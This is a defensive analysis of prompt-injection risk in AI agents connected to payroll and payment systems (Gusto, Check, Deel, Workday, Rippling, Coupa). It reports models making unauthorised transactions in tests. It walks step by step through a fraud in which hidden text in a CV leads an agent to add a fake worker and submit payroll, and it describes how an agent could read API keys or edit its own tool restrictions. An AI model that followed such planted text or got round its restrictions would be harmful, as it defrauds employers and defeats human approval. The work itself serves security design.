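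An agent can also make an unauthorised payment without any injected text. OpenAI tested its models on office tasks with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised transactions in 6.8% of the relevant tests, compared with 38.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Adding written instructions on when to ask the user for approval lowered the rates to 4.3% for Astra and 7.4% for Sol. OpenAI designed these tasks to provoke mistakes, so the rates in ordinary work should be lower.

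### What a low rate means across thousands of documents

A single attack against Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. If an agent reads *n* documents that each contain one attack, and each attack independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Only the malicious documents count towards *n*. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 CVs and emails a year, and one in a thousand contains an attack. If each of those ten attacks has a 0.2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 2%. If one document in a hundred contains an attack, there are 100 attacks and the chance rises to about 18%. In OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, attacks hidden in outside material succeeded 3.77% of the time on average. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 100 attacks would be 98%.

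In practice the outcomes are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on that older model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% of the time with 100 attempts, for which the formula would predict 99%. The rate is probably lower than predicted because some agents and tasks are much easier to attack than others, and further attempts achieve little against the difficult ones.

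This makes the average less reassuring for any particular company. An average of 0.2% could mean that every agent has the same small weakness, or that 98% of agents are completely safe and attacks on the other 2% succeed one time in ten. A company using one of those vulnerable agents would almost certainly be breached if it were attacked 100 times. A company can't tell from the published average how vulnerable its own agent is, so it would have to run its own tests.

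The attacker can try many companies at once, because sending another CV costs almost nothing. If he sends the same planted CV to 5,000 companies whose agents can add workers and pay them, a 0.2% success rate gives him ten salaries on average, even if the attacks are not independent.

An approval gate reduces the number of successful attacks in proportion to the share that reviewers catch. If they catch nine in ten planted workers, an attacker who plants ten can expect to collect one salary. If none of the agents has permission to create workers, he collects none from this attack, however many CVs he sends.

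## Gusto's payroll connector, from reading data to running payroll

Gusto's own MCP server, which links a company's Gusto account to AI products such as Claude and ChatGPT, was once limited to reading data. AuditFriendly's *Can Claude or another AI agent run payroll in Gusto?* quotes documentation in which Gusto described every tool as "read-only" and said the server could not run payroll, transfer money, create or change employees, or alter their pay. Its tools, about three dozen in all, only listed records or looked them up. An attacker might have tricked an agent into revealing salaries, but could not have used the server to add someone to the payroll or pay them.

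Gusto's current documentation no longer contains that promise. It lists 72 tools. Most still only read or calculate, but one adds employees and another submits the payroll. AuditFriendly still answers "No" to the title question of its undated page, so a company relying on that page would badly underestimate what its agent can do.

### How the server gained the power to pay

Gusto's terms for the server already allowed for this change. In those terms, last updated on 13 October 2025, Gusto (2025) says that employers may use an AI model's output in payroll processing and that Gusto may change the server with or without notice.

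This Week in Fintech reports that Gusto announced payroll inside ChatGPT on a Tuesday, for a select group of customers. Bramwell (2026), in *Gusto Launches Payroll Inside ChatGPT*, wrote on Friday 23 January that the announcement had come that week, so the date was 20 January. Gusto extended the feature to Claude and Slack on 8 April, according to Bramwell (2026), in *Gusto Brings Payroll Into Claude and Slack*.

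The changelog in Gusto's documentation dates `update_payroll`, which edits a run before submission, to July 2026. It gives no date for `run_payroll`, `create_company` or `manage_company_members`, the tool that adds employees. PromptArmor's *Gusto Connector Risk* lists 41 tools for Claude. Of these, 38 look up information, and the other three are `calculate_payroll`, `submit_payroll` and `run_payroll`. The list lacks an earnings-summary tool that Gusto released in April, so Claude could probably call `run_payroll` by about then.

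The older list had separate tools for calculating a payroll run and submitting it. Only `run_payroll` remains in the current documentation, and it does both, so an agent that calls it has no obvious place to stop for the preview that Gusto's API allows. In the sample conversation on OpenAI's *Gusto* page, the user asks to see a summary before telling ChatGPT to submit, but this sensible order depends on the user.

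Running payroll is still an early-access feature for a limited set of customers, according to Gusto's help article on the connectors. Gusto says more than 42,000 companies have connected the server, but it doesn't say how many can run payroll through it.

### The planted worker, tool by tool

Suppose the company whose agent read the CV with the hidden paragraph uses Gusto's server. It is eligible to run payroll, and it has granted the agent every permission on offer. The four steps of the fraud then look like this:

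| Step | What the agent can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Create the worker | Call `manage_company_members` with a name, employment terms and a salary | – |
| Attach a bank account | Have Gusto send the worker a self-onboarding invitation | Enter the account number |
| Put an amount in the run | Set the salary when creating the worker, or adjust the run with `update_payroll` | Create an extra run |
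| Submit the run | Call `run_payroll` | Cancel the run afterwards |

Adding the bank account is the only step the agent can't complete, and self-onboarding lets the attacker complete it. The planted paragraph gives the attacker's email address as the new employee's, so he receives the invitation and presumably the request for bank details. Having workers enter their own bank details keeps honest employees' account numbers out of the chat, but it doesn't help when the worker is the thief.

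Existing employees are much safer because none of the 72 tools, as Gusto describes them, changes an employee's account number. An attacker therefore could not use the connector to divert their deposits in the way Microsoft found at US universities.

Gumloop, a platform for building AI workflows, reproduces the descriptions that Gusto gives the model for many of its tools, which include further limits. `update_payroll` can't create a new payroll, so the planted worker can only be paid through one that already exists, normally the next scheduled run. The server also won't switch an employee to direct deposit without a bank account on file.

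The connector also has no tool for paying contractors, so a planted contractor would receive no money through it. It has no tool for canceling a payroll either, so if the agent submits one by mistake, an administrator has to notice and cancel it in Gusto before the deadline.

A dishonest employee would have an easier time than a planted worker, because he needs only the last two steps. `update_payroll` can change a bonus, or the hours of an hourly worker. The employee could hide an instruction in his timesheet notes, which the agent reads through another Gusto tool when it prepares the run. The server checks that his record already includes that type of pay and, for hours, that his job allows them to be edited. Nothing in the tool's description suggests that it checks whether anyone awarded him the bonus. The company already pays into his bank account, so a rule that flags new payees would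 not catch him either.

### Details that stay out of the chat

Gusto does reserve some steps for the user. When a new company has to sign a form or name its signatory, the agent can only open a secure Gusto panel, where the user completes the step. Gusto says this tool never collects a signature or a Social Security number in the chat. To connect the account that funds the payroll, the agent opens a page hosted by Plaid, a company that links bank accounts to other software, and the user enters the bank details there.

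This is good design because a model can't leak a number it has never received, and injected text can't make it sign a form if it has no tool for signing.

But the panels cover company setup, and the planted worker is added later, when the company already has a signatory and a funded account. The fraud uses both without changing either. The Plaid page controls which account wages come from, but the fraud depends on which account they go to, so seeing "Plaid" in the tool list could easily give an administrator false reassurance.

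### Permissions chosen at connection

When an administrator connects an AI product, Gusto asks which permissions to grant, and its servers enforce that choice. Eddie Kim, Gusto's chief technology officer, told This Week in Fintech that payroll actions from ChatGPT use only the scopes the administrator authorised. This is the connector's most dependable control because it applies regardless of what the model has read or how the customer has set up the AI product.

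The connector, like the API, seems to separate editing a payroll run from submitting it. According to the description Gumloop reproduces, `update_payroll` returns a list of problems blocking the run only if the caller has the `payrolls:run` scope, which implies that some callers lack it. A company could therefore have its agent enter the hours and bonuses and leave submission to the owner.

An administrator's control over permissions seems to depend on the AI product. Gusto tells customers in its help article to choose the read and write permissions they want, but it mentions limits on shared data only for Claude and Slack. The setup instructions include a step for selecting data types in Claude but not in ChatGPT. An administrator using ChatGPT should read the authorisation screen closely before accepting it.

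The permissions also apply to every company on the connection. A bookkeeper who connects twenty clients can't let the agent run payroll for one while limiting it to reading records for the other nineteen. The bookkeeper tells the agent which client to work on, so whose payroll it changes depends on how the model interprets the conversation. Text planted in one client's files could lead the agent to change another client's payroll.

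Only a full administrator can connect the server. This keeps junior staff from connecting it, but it also means that the person choosing the agent's permissions has every permission and may never have had to think about how to divide them.

A connection made while the connector was read-only probably hasn't gained new permissions on its own, because Gusto tells customers to disconnect and reconnect when they want to change access. But Gusto also recommends reconnecting to fix several common errors. For a "Permission denied" error, it tells customers to reconnect and select all the necessary data categories. An administrator in a hurry may select everything, which could give the connector new permissions. A company that approved the connector as read-only should recheck its current scopes with Gusto's `get_token_info` tool.

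### Confirming each call in the AI client

The AI client is the program the user chats in, such as Claude or ChatGPT. Many clients can ask the user before each tool call, but many can also run calls without asking. Gusto calls it "critical" that customers never turn on automatic execution, and wants them to review every call before approving it.

This approval step depends entirely on the customer's settings. The user clicks "allow" in the client, which then sends the call to Gusto. Gusto's documentation doesn't mention the client sending any proof of that click, so the server presumably treats a call that a person reviewed the same as one that ran automatically. Under the terms for the server, Gusto does not review or verify the model's output, and the employer alone is responsible for human review.

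Even a careful owner may not learn much from the approval prompt. A client can show the tool's name and the inputs the model filled in. For `manage_company_members`, these would include the new worker's name and salary, which the owner needs to see. For `run_payroll`, which acts on an existing payroll, the input may be little more than that payroll's identifier. The names and amounts are in Gusto, and the owner knows them only from what the agent wrote in the chat. A manipulated agent could leave the planted worker out of its summary and still make a call that looks correct.

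An owner who follows Gusto's advice also has to approve every harmless lookup. In Gusto's example, asking how many people work in each department takes two calls, and each needs approval. So many approvals are a burden for a small business and a likely cause of approval fatigue.

### Keeping other tools out of the session

Gusto advises customers not to connect any other MCP server to a session that uses its own. It warns that the model might send payroll data to another service. Following this advice would also help against prompt injection. For example, if the session has no email tool, the agent can't open an email that contains a planted instruction.

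Gusto's server can't enforce the warning against connecting other servers, because it receives only the calls sent to it and can't detect what else the client is connected to. But the product page that carries the warning also promotes the connector by saying that it puts payroll data "alongside email, spreadsheets, and the other tools" that the client already uses. Gusto's *More Ways to Run Payroll and Stay Ahead of Compliance*, an announcement about ChatGPT, includes examples of taking hours and tips from a spreadsheet and sending labour costs to a budget sheet.

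Both can be true to a degree, because a user can upload a spreadsheet without connecting a second server. But the uploaded file or a timesheet note inside Gusto may contain planted text. For real isolation, a company would have to prevent any session with payroll tools from reading anything an outsider could have written, and give up several of the uses that Gusto recommends.

### What Gusto says about approval

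Gusto promises customers on its product page that "every write comes back to you for confirmation", and its page for the Claude connector says nothing moves without that confirmation. In the ChatGPT announcement, Gusto says that business owners review and approve anything that affects their payroll before it runs.

Read literally, this would be a strong approval check on Gusto's servers, but the help article suggests something weaker. It says that a connected platform could submit payroll for processing, that the customer is "solely responsible" for reviewing actions before they happen, and that Gusto strongly recommends against letting tools run without approval. If the server held every change until an owner confirmed it, a customer who ignored this recommendation would still have to approve the payroll, so the warning would hardly be needed.

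Gusto may have a further check that it hasn't described in detail. In the April announcement, *Gusto Now Works Where You Do*, chief product officer Cosgrove says that running payroll combines the conversation with "trusted Gusto interfaces" that owners already know. If that means a Gusto panel that lists the run and has its own submit button, approval happens outside the model, and a planted paragraph can't supply it. If it means a formatted summary followed by a question in the chat, the model still makes the decisive call. Cosgrove doesn't say which.

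Gusto provides demo companies with fictional employees for testing the server. An administrator could connect one, turn on automatic execution, and ask the agent to run payroll to see whether anything stops it. Until someone has done this, the safest assumption is that the approval Gusto promises is the prompt in the AI client, and that a user who turns off the prompt also removes the approval.

The customer also has little control over how the connector might change. Anthropic's *Gusto*, the directory entry for the connector, warns that Anthropic can't verify that a developer's tools won't change.

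### What a "confirmed" parameter proves

Gusto's `create_company` tool, which opens a new Gusto account for a business, seems to have a confirmation built in. The agent calls it twice. The first call sets the `confirmed` parameter to false so that the user can verify the account's email address. The second sets it to true, and Gusto creates the company.

The model fills in this parameter, as it does every other input, so `confirmed: true` doesn't prove that the user agreed. A model could also send it after misreading the conversation or mistaking a planted sentence for the user's consent. The flight server that accepted any transaction number in the right format had the same weakness.

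The parameter forces the agent to make two calls, which gives a well-behaved model a natural point to request approval and probably prevents many accidents. That may be enough for creating a company, where the main danger is a typing error, but it would not be enough for paying wages.

Gusto also uses its tool descriptions to instruct the model to get the user's approval. In Gumloop's copy of the `update_payroll` description, the model must show the user the current values and get approval for the exact change before calling the tool. As with any rule in a prompt, the model may not follow this one, and the server cannot tell whether it did.

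The server can verify that a person approved a payroll run only if approval requires something the agent can't produce. This could be a click in a Gusto panel that the agent can't operate, or a one-time code sent to the owner through a channel the agent can't read. In either case, the approval should cover the exact contents of the run, which storing a hash of those contents would ensure.

### Stronger and weaker gates in Gusto's other products

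Gusto has built stricter approval controls into its own agent, Cofounder, which is in early access and can prepare and submit payroll from a chat or on a schedule. For each area of the account, the customer chooses whether Cofounder has no access, must ask each time or can always act. Gusto says Cofounder always asks before submitting payroll, even if the customer has selected "Always allow", and also requires a two-step verification code for the most sensitive actions.

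A careless customer therefore can't turn off Cofounder's approval gate. The lack of such a gate is the main gap in the connector's documented protections. Gusto can promise this for Cofounder because it runs Cofounder itself, but it doesn't control how Claude or ChatGPT handles a prompt. Gusto could still apply the same rule to the connector by having its server hold every `run_payroll` call until the owner enters a code in Gusto.

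Cofounder's approval step still relies on the owner to read what he approves, possibly on a phone, since Cofounder can ask for approval by text message. Cofounder can also connect to Gmail, so it might be able to read a code sent by email. Gusto doesn't specify which actions require a code.

Gusto's command-line tool has the opposite arrangement. It lets programmers and agents work with a Gusto account by typing commands. In the tool's beta terms, which took effect on 6 July 2026, Gusto (2026) warns that automated systems may run commands with no person reviewing them in real time, and makes the customer responsible for adding checkpoints before payroll submissions. Gusto also treats valid login credentials as "conclusive evidence of authorization", whether a person or a program used them, so every action by a confused deputy counts as authorised.

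The command-line tool includes a command that can call any part of Gusto's API within its granted scopes, which may include the call that attaches a bank account. The connector has no bank-account tool, but a company that relies on that restriction should check that the same agent can't also use the command line.

If the agent makes a serious mistake through the command line, Gusto will make reasonable efforts to help reverse it, provided the customer reports it within 72 hours of discovering it. The offer excludes commands that an agent properly submitted within the limits the customer set. A payment to a planted worker might well be excluded, because every command in the fraud would be valid.

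### One extra salary in a company of thirteen

Most of these gates end with a person looking at a payroll, and Gusto's demo company gives an idea of what that person would see. It has 13 employees and pays them every two weeks. Its three runs in September and October 2025 each came to $27,509.23 before deductions.

Suppose an attacker adds a worker to the payroll at $80,000 a year. With 26 pay periods, each run costs $3,076.92 more (80,000 ÷ 26), which raises its total by 11.2% to $30,586.15.

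An owner who remembered the last total would notice a change, because the gross figure had been the same to the cent three times in a row. She would also spot an unfamiliar name, because the list is short enough to read in a few seconds. In a company of this size, she should catch the planted worker as long as she checks the list in Gusto and doesn't rely only on the agent's account of it.

A month later, the owner would find it harder to spot the planted worker from the total. The demo company hired two people in November, at $85,000 each. Once both receive full pay, they add $6,538.46 to each run, bringing the correct total to $34,047.69, or 23.8% more than in October. If the planted worker starts at the same time, the increase is 35.0%. The owner expects an increase because she has just hired people, and few owners would work out in their heads that it should be 24% rather than 35%. She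 would do better to count the new names, because there would be three instead of two.

If the attacker waits until the new hires are established, the planted worker adds $3,076.92 to a $34,047.69 payroll, an increase of 9.0%. That is below the threshold Gusto suggests in its announcement of Cofounder, where a sample instruction asks for a text message about anomalies greater than 10% from the previous payroll. The rule would catch the planted worker in October but not in December. It would miss a planted worker with an $80,000 salary whenever the previous payroll was above $30,769, which is a very small payroll. At a company of 300 with the demo company's October average of about $2,500 per employee, the worker would add 0.4%.

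An attacker can also ask for less. On $40,000 a year, his worker would add only 5.6% to the October run.

A percentage threshold is good at catching a misplaced decimal point but can easily miss one extra person. To catch that person, a list of everyone who was not in the last run works equally well at either size of company. Gusto's documentation includes a suitable sample prompt for finding who has joined since a given date. The owner should look this up in Gusto herself, because the agent may have added the extra name.

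### Why Gusto widened the access

Gusto argues for these tools on the grounds that small businesses spend too much time on payroll. In its ChatGPT announcement, Gusto describes payroll week at a firm with a dozen employees, where someone has to chase hours from a spreadsheet, make sure a new hire's details reached the system and double-check a bonus. Kim argued to This Week in Fintech that owners already plan and think through decisions in ChatGPT, so the context is there and they save time by not switching between systems.

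With a read-only connector, the agent can work out the correct hours, but a person has to type them into Gusto, and people mistype numbers. An agent that copies 12 timesheets accurately may prevent more wrong payments in an ordinary year than it causes. Many of these owners also have no payroll clerk or finance manager. They already hire the staff, enter the pay and approve the run themselves, so an agent doesn't remove any division of duties.

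Gusto's supporting figures are weaker. Cosgrove cites Gusto's own research, in which four out of five small businesses using AI saw productivity rise by 20% or more, and 62% of owners said AI would help level the playing field with larger competitors. These figures are about AI in general and don't measure how much time the payroll tools save or how often an agent gets a payroll wrong. In the ChatGPT announcement, Gusto quotes one customer, a director at a cleaning company, who uses the connector to model staffing costs, which he could have done with the read-only version.

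The benefits and the dangers also come from different tools. Nearly all the work in Gusto's example is preparation, and the agent can do it by reading records, correcting hours and entering bonuses. Submitting the run takes the owner a moment every two weeks, so `run_payroll` saves her very little, and withholding it gives her a reason to open Gusto and read the list of names. `manage_company_members` saves more time per use, but a firm with a dozen employees may hire only two or three people a year. Entering their details by hand is worth the little extra time because it keeps the agent from adding a planted worker.

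## Check's payroll tools and what a company can withhold

Check supplies payroll software that other companies build into their own products. A company that makes scheduling software for restaurants, for example, could use Check to let its customers pay their staff. Check calls these companies partners, and one partner may handle payroll for hundreds of employers.

On 26 March, Check (2026) announced an MCP server with more than 260 operations. The server had 270 tools when Check wrote its overview and 317 when it wrote *Hosted (Remote)*, a newer guide. Unlike Gusto's connector, the server can add a bank account. An agent with every Check tool could therefore complete the planted-worker fraud without help, using `create_employee`, `create_bank_account`, `create_payroll_item` and `approve_payroll`. To prevent this, a company has to remove tools itself.

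### Read-only mode, categories and single tools

Read-only mode removes every tool that creates, changes, deletes or approves a record. The agent can still answer questions about last month's wages, but it can't carry out any step of the fraud. It also can't draft a pay run, since a draft is a new record.

Even read-only mode may expose more than a company expects. The server has tools called `reveal_employee_ssn` and `reveal_bank_account_number`. Glama's *mcp-server-check*, a copy of Check's own notes for developers, lists both as GET requests, which only read data. If read-only mode keeps these tools, a manipulated agent could collect Social Security numbers and full bank account numbers. A company should exclude both tools by name unless the agent needs them.

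Check also groups its tools into toolsets, and a company can choose which to enable. Leaving out `bank_accounts` removes six tools. But the toolsets are organized by type of record, even though the fraud depends on what the agent does to the record. The `payrolls` toolset contains both `create_payroll` and `approve_payroll`, and `employees` contains both `list_employees` and `create_employee`. A company therefore can't use toolsets alone to let an agent draft a payroll run but not approve it, or read the staff list but not add to it.

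To make those distinctions, a company has to exclude individual tools. Check gives the example of excluding `create_bank_account`, but an agent without that tool can still redirect payments. It can use `update_bank_account` to change the details of an existing account, or `retry_payment` to send a failed payment to a new one. It can also use `create_employee_payment_setup_component` to create a link to a payment set-up form. If that form accepts bank details, as its name suggests, an agent that can also send email could send the link to an attacker, who would fill in the form.

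A list of excluded tools also goes out of date. Check had 18 toolsets at the time of its overview and now has 23. One of the new ones, `corrections`, repairs past payrolls and includes `approve_correction`, which moves money. If Check has enabled corrections for a partner that excluded only `approve_payroll` in the spring, that partner's agent may now have a second way to pay people.

Check has two broader switches that don't need updating as it adds tools. One removes seven tools that move money or change bank accounts, including `approve_payroll`. The other removes tools with irreversible effects, including every tool whose name begins with `approve_`. Glama's copy of the money-movement list omits `approve_correction`, although the same notes describe it as moving money. The second switch removes it, so a company should use both. Even with both on, `create_employee` remains available.

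An allowlist is safer than any of these exclusions. The company lists the tools its agent may use, and the server withholds all others, including any that Check adds later.

### Ten tools for preparing a pay run

Suppose an agent prepares a company's fortnightly payroll for its existing staff. It already has the approved timesheets, and the payroll manager will review and approve the finished run. Going by Check's descriptions, ten tools should be enough:

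- `list_employees` and `get_employee`, to find who works there
- `get_company_paydays`, to find the next payday
- `list_earning_rates`, to look up rates of pay
- `list_payrolls` and `get_payroll`, to compare the draft with earlier runs
- `create_payroll`, to open the draft
- `create_payroll_item` and `update_payroll_item`, to enter and correct each person's pay
- `preview_payroll`, to calculate the result before approval

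Seven of these tools only read or calculate. The company could try the list in Check's sandbox, a test environment that moves no real money, and add a tool if the agent needs it.

The next table shows what the company gains and loses by withholding the tools for each step of the fraud.

| Fraud step | Tools to withhold | Work left for people |
|---|---|---|
| Create the worker | `create_employee`, `onboard_employee`, `create_contractor`, `onboard_contractor` | Entering new hires and contractors |
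| Attach a bank account | `create_bank_account`, `update_bank_account`, `retry_payment`, `create_employee_payment_setup_component` | Setting up accounts and retrying failed payments |
| Put an amount in the run | `create_payroll_item`, `update_payroll_item`, `bulk_update_payroll_items`, `create_contractor_payment` | Entering everyone's pay |
| Submit the run | `approve_payroll`, `approve_correction` | Approving each run |

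The agent needs tools that enter pay to do its job, so this company lets it use two of them. The company's exclusions add little work, since new hires are few and the manager was going to approve the run anyway.

With only these ten tools, the agent can't add the planted worker, but it can still overpay people already on file. Check's restrictions apply to whole tools and don't limit amounts, so an agent that can call `update_payroll_item` to correct one person's hours could also use it to inflate someone's bonus. A dishonest employee could plant a request for the larger bonus in a timesheet note, as with Gusto's connector. A former employee whose record and bank account haven't been removed might also get herself back into a payroll run. The manager would have to catch either problem by comparing the draft with the last run and the approved hours.

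The company could restrict the agent further by writing its own tool, much as Tenable's travel agent needed one that accepts only dates. The tool would take an employee and a pay period, fetch the approved hours from the timesheet system and enter them, so the agent could not choose an amount. A person would again have to handle bonuses, so whether the tool is worth building depends on how many bonuses the company pays.

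### Hiding a tool, refusing a call and issuing a weaker credential

A company can withhold a tool by leaving it off the list it gives the model. This prevents many accidents, because a model rarely calls a tool whose name isn't in its input. But hiding a tool is weak protection on its own, because Check publishes its tool names and an attacker can put the name `approve_payroll` in the planted text.

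Check's server hides excluded tools from the agent's searches and also refuses direct calls to them, returning an error before any request reaches the payroll API. According to Deel's *Authorization*, anyone can read Deel's list of tools without logging in, but the server checks the token's scopes whenever someone calls one. Leaving the list public loses little security, because refusing unauthorized calls provides nearly all the protection.

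Both methods depend on the agent having no other route to the API. Check's MCP server uses an API key that can approve payrolls even if the server doesn't allow it. *Self-Hosted*, Check's guide for companies that run the server themselves, includes a sample set-up for Claude Desktop that puts the key in a configuration file on the user's computer. An agent that can read files and run commands on that computer could copy the key and call the API directly. It wouldn't need to write a program, since Check offers a command-line tool that works with the same key and covers the same operations.

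The agent might also change the restrictions. On a self-hosted server, they are environment variables, which are settings a program reads when it starts. If they are in a file the agent can edit, the agent can delete them and wait for the next restart, or start a second copy of the server without them. This takes more steps than calling a tool, so an attack has more chances to fail, but an attacker can list the steps in a planted paragraph.

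Check also runs a hosted version of the server, where customers can't set environment variables. Instead, the AI client sends the restrictions as HTTP headers (extra lines of information that accompany a request). A company that runs its own remote server can set limits there that no header can loosen. Customers of the hosted version can't set such limits, so deleting the header presumably restores the tools it withheld. Whoever controls the client's configuration therefore controls the restrictions, and that may be an employee if the client runs on their laptop.

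ChatGPT and Gemini connectors accept only a web address and can't send headers. Check provides a read-only address that a company can use for a shared connector. Check describes no address that excludes individual tools, so a company using ChatGPT with the hosted server seems limited to either read-only access or everything the user's login allows.

An API key that couldn't approve payrolls would solve most of these problems, because the API would refuse the call whichever way it arrived. Check doesn't appear to issue such a key. It warns that an API key gives access to the whole partner account, and for an unattended agent it recommends a separate key together with read-only mode or toolset limits. The partner can revoke a separate key without disrupting its other software, but until it does, that key has the same access as any other.

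A partner can get nearly the same result by running the restricted server on another machine. The key and the settings stay there, and the agent can only send requests over the network. Check's experimental code mode uses a similar arrangement. The model writes a short program, and Check runs it in an isolated virtual machine that never receives the key.

The company can test the exclusion in the sandbox by asking the agent to run `approve_payroll`, which should fail, and then asking it to find the API key and use it with the command-line tool. If the second request succeeds, the exclusion protects against careless mistakes by the agent but not against a determined attacker.

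### One operation that runs every other tool

An AI client connected to Check normally sees three tools, `search_tools`, `list_toolsets` and `run_tool`, instead of all 317. To approve a payroll, the agent calls `run_tool` with `approve_payroll` as one of the inputs. Check designed it this way because descriptions of several hundred tools would take up much of the text a model can process at once. Paddle (2026), a payments company, also gives agents its full API through three tools.

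Check's exclusions still work, because the server applies them to the tool named inside the call. But an AI client that uses the tool's name to decide when to prompt for approval can't distinguish looking up a payday from paying 300 people, because the name is `run_tool` in both cases. A user who clicks "don't ask again" on the lookup might also turn off the prompt for the payment. This is an inference from how the two systems work, and neither Check nor Anthropic describes such a case.

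According to Anthropic, users of its coding agent, Claude Code, can allow an MCP tool by name but can't limit that permission to particular inputs. Allowing `run_tool` therefore seems to allow everything the server hasn't excluded. A user can write a rule that blocks `run_tool` when the input is `approve_payroll`, but must pass it on the command line because Claude Code skips rules of that kind in a settings file. Rules also can't match values nested inside another input, where `run_tool` can carry the employee and the amount.

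The opposite problem arises when a client relies on tool labels. Anthropic explains in its criteria for connectors that Claude can run tools labelled read-only without asking, but always asks before running those labelled destructive. Check labels `run_tool` destructive, which is correct because it can approve a payroll, but Claude would also have to ask about every harmless lookup it runs with that tool. A careful user could tell the requests apart if the prompt shows the inputs, but she would have to read them each time.

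Anthropic doesn't accept this design in its connector directory. It rejects any tool that both reads and writes, even if the description explains which operations are safe. It also bars software that transfers money, unless Anthropic has agreed to an exception in writing. So the version of Check in the directory leaves out the tools that move money, such as payroll approval. This is a sensible default, but a user can get the full set by adding Check as a custom connector using its web address.

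Companies that run the server themselves can control approvals more precisely by setting `CHECK_TOOL_MODE=all`, which lists every tool separately. The client can then run `list_employees` automatically but ask for approval before running `create_payroll`. Check calls this the legacy mode, and it would be unwieldy with around 300 tools. An allowlist of ten tools keeps the descriptions short, so `run_tool` is no longer needed. Check lists no header for this setting, so customers of the hosted server probably can't use it.

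Code mode makes individual approval even harder. One program can make up to 200 calls by default, and according to Glama's copy of the notes, MCP has no approval for each call inside a program. Check instead requires the program to name the tools it will use to change data, and the client can show those names before the program runs. A user would see that the program will call `update_payroll_item`, but would have to read the code to learn whose pay it changes. A client can turn on code mode by itself unless the server excludes `run_code` and `get_stubs`.

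### Whose authority the agent uses

A company's choice of credential also determines whose permissions the agent has before any tools are removed. Payroll products handle this in quite different ways:

| Product | Whose authority | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Check, with an API key | The partner company's | Filters on the MCP server |
| Check, with a user login | The person who logged in | That person's permissions and any filters |
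| Deel | The person who approved the connection | Scopes on the token |
| Workday, delegate mode | The person using the agent | That person's permissions and the agent's allowed skills |
| Workday, ambient mode | The agent's own account | Permissions given to that account |
| Rippling | The person using the agent | That person's permissions and the company's approval rules |

Check's API key is the broadest of these. If the restaurant software company gives an agent this key to answer support emails, an instruction planted in one restaurant's email could make the agent change another restaurant's payroll, because the key works for both. If a support worker instead connects the agent through her login to Console, Check's web application, the agent can do only what her account can do. Companies use keys for unattended agents because nobody is there to log in.

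Deel has separate permissions for reading and writing. An agent that checks hours can have `timesheets:read` without `timesheets:write`, so text in a timesheet can't make it alter one. This separation helps less when an agent needs to change personnel records, because `people:write` covers so much. Deel's access tokens expire after an hour, which limits the damage if someone steals one but does little against prompt injection, because the agent can keep renewing its access. For clients that can't use the normal login, a user can generate a personal Deel token and paste it into a configuration file, where it may be as exposed as Check's key.

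In its guide to agents, Workday (2026) distinguishes delegate mode, for work a person requests, from ambient mode, for background work that starts on a schedule or after an event. In delegate mode, an agent can do only what the company allows it to do and the user may also do. In ambient mode, it can do everything the company allows it to do, regardless of who or what started the work.

Suppose a company allows an agent only to read records and edit payroll runs. In delegate mode, a payroll manager who can add workers, change accounts, and edit and approve runs gets an agent that can read and edit, while a clerk who can only read records gets an agent that can only read them. In ambient mode, the agent can always read and edit. If it starts whenever a new document arrives, a stranger can send a document and trigger an agent that can edit the payroll. This is the confused deputy problem again,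 and the only protection is to keep *A*, the set of permissions the company allows the agent, very small.

For a delegate request, Workday first checks whether the user belongs to a group that may use that skill of the agent, and then whether the user could view the data or take the action without the agent. The audit log records both the agent that acted and the user it acted for, so an investigator can tell a manager's own changes from her agent's. Workday makes an exception for its Financial Audit Agent, which retrieves supporting documents before checking the user's access to them. The check happens when the user tries to view the documents. That agent has read-only access to the financial data, so the exception can't lead to a payment.

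Rippling, which sells personnel and payroll software, gives its agent the permissions of whoever is chatting with it. Rippling argues that companies can't trust a language model to withhold data correctly, so the software should never give the model anything the user couldn't see. This is a good argument, because an employee who isn't allowed to see a colleague's salary can't get it from the agent, however he words the request. If the agent used a shared account that could read every salary, the only safeguard would be the model's refusal to reveal them.

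Inherited permissions are also easy to maintain. When a manager changes departments, her agent's access changes with hers, so nobody has to update a second set of permissions. Rippling says an agent's changes go through the same approvals as a person's. If the finance director has to approve bonuses, a personnel administrator can't bypass that approval by asking the agent to add them, so the company keeps its existing segregation of duties.

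An agent that inherits an administrator's permissions has more access than least privilege allows, because her permissions cover everything her job may require and each task needs only a few of them. If she asks for a list of staff by department, the agent only needs to read names and departments, but it can also change pay. The company gave her that power because it trusts her to tell a job applicant's claims from instructions, and the agent doesn't inherit that ability.

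In one of Rippling's examples, an administrator uploads a messy spreadsheet of bonuses and asks the agent to add them to payroll. The agent matches the names to employee records, converts the currencies and stages the run for approval. If a department head has slipped an extra bonus into the spreadsheet, the agent will probably stage that too, with the administrator's full authority. The company then relies on whoever approves the run to catch it. In a small firm, that may be the same administrator, who used the agent to avoid going through the spreadsheet line by line.

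Inherited permissions therefore work well as an upper limit when the agent also has a narrower limit of its own. Workday's delegate mode provides this narrower limit, and so do the permissions an administrator chooses when connecting Gusto. If a product offers only inherited permissions, an administrator could create a second account with a narrower role and use the agent from there. This might also help a company that connects ChatGPT to Check, since ChatGPT can't exclude individual tools but the agent still has only the permissions of the Console user who logs in.

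## Coupa's payment agent and release by a person

Coupa sells software that companies use to order goods and pay suppliers. One of its AI agents groups invoices into batches so that a company can pay many suppliers at once. Coupa (2026) announced on 20 August that in five weeks of production use this agent "autonomously ran" 14 batches, with 2,395 payments worth $20.1 million.

The money went to suppliers rather than staff, but the frauds are much the same. A fake supplier is the equivalent of a ghost employee, and a thief can divert a real supplier's money by changing its account number, as with wages.

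### Who releases the money

The agent that "ran" the payments didn't send the money itself, according to PYMNTS's *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say*. It does everything up to the last step, and a person or a separate system has to approve the release. Coupa doesn't mention this approval in its announcement, but it explains in a description of its payment product that each batch needs approval under the customer's "DOA rules" and then runs automatically. DOA stands for delegation of authority, a company's rules on who may approve spending and up to what amount.

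The two accounts are consistent, but neither establishes that a person read anything. A "separate system" could be a program that approves every batch below a certain total. Coupa's figures measure how much work the agent did but provide little evidence of how safely it did it. Coupa doesn't report how many of the 14 batches a person reviewed, how many payments anyone removed, or how many payments turned out to be wrong.

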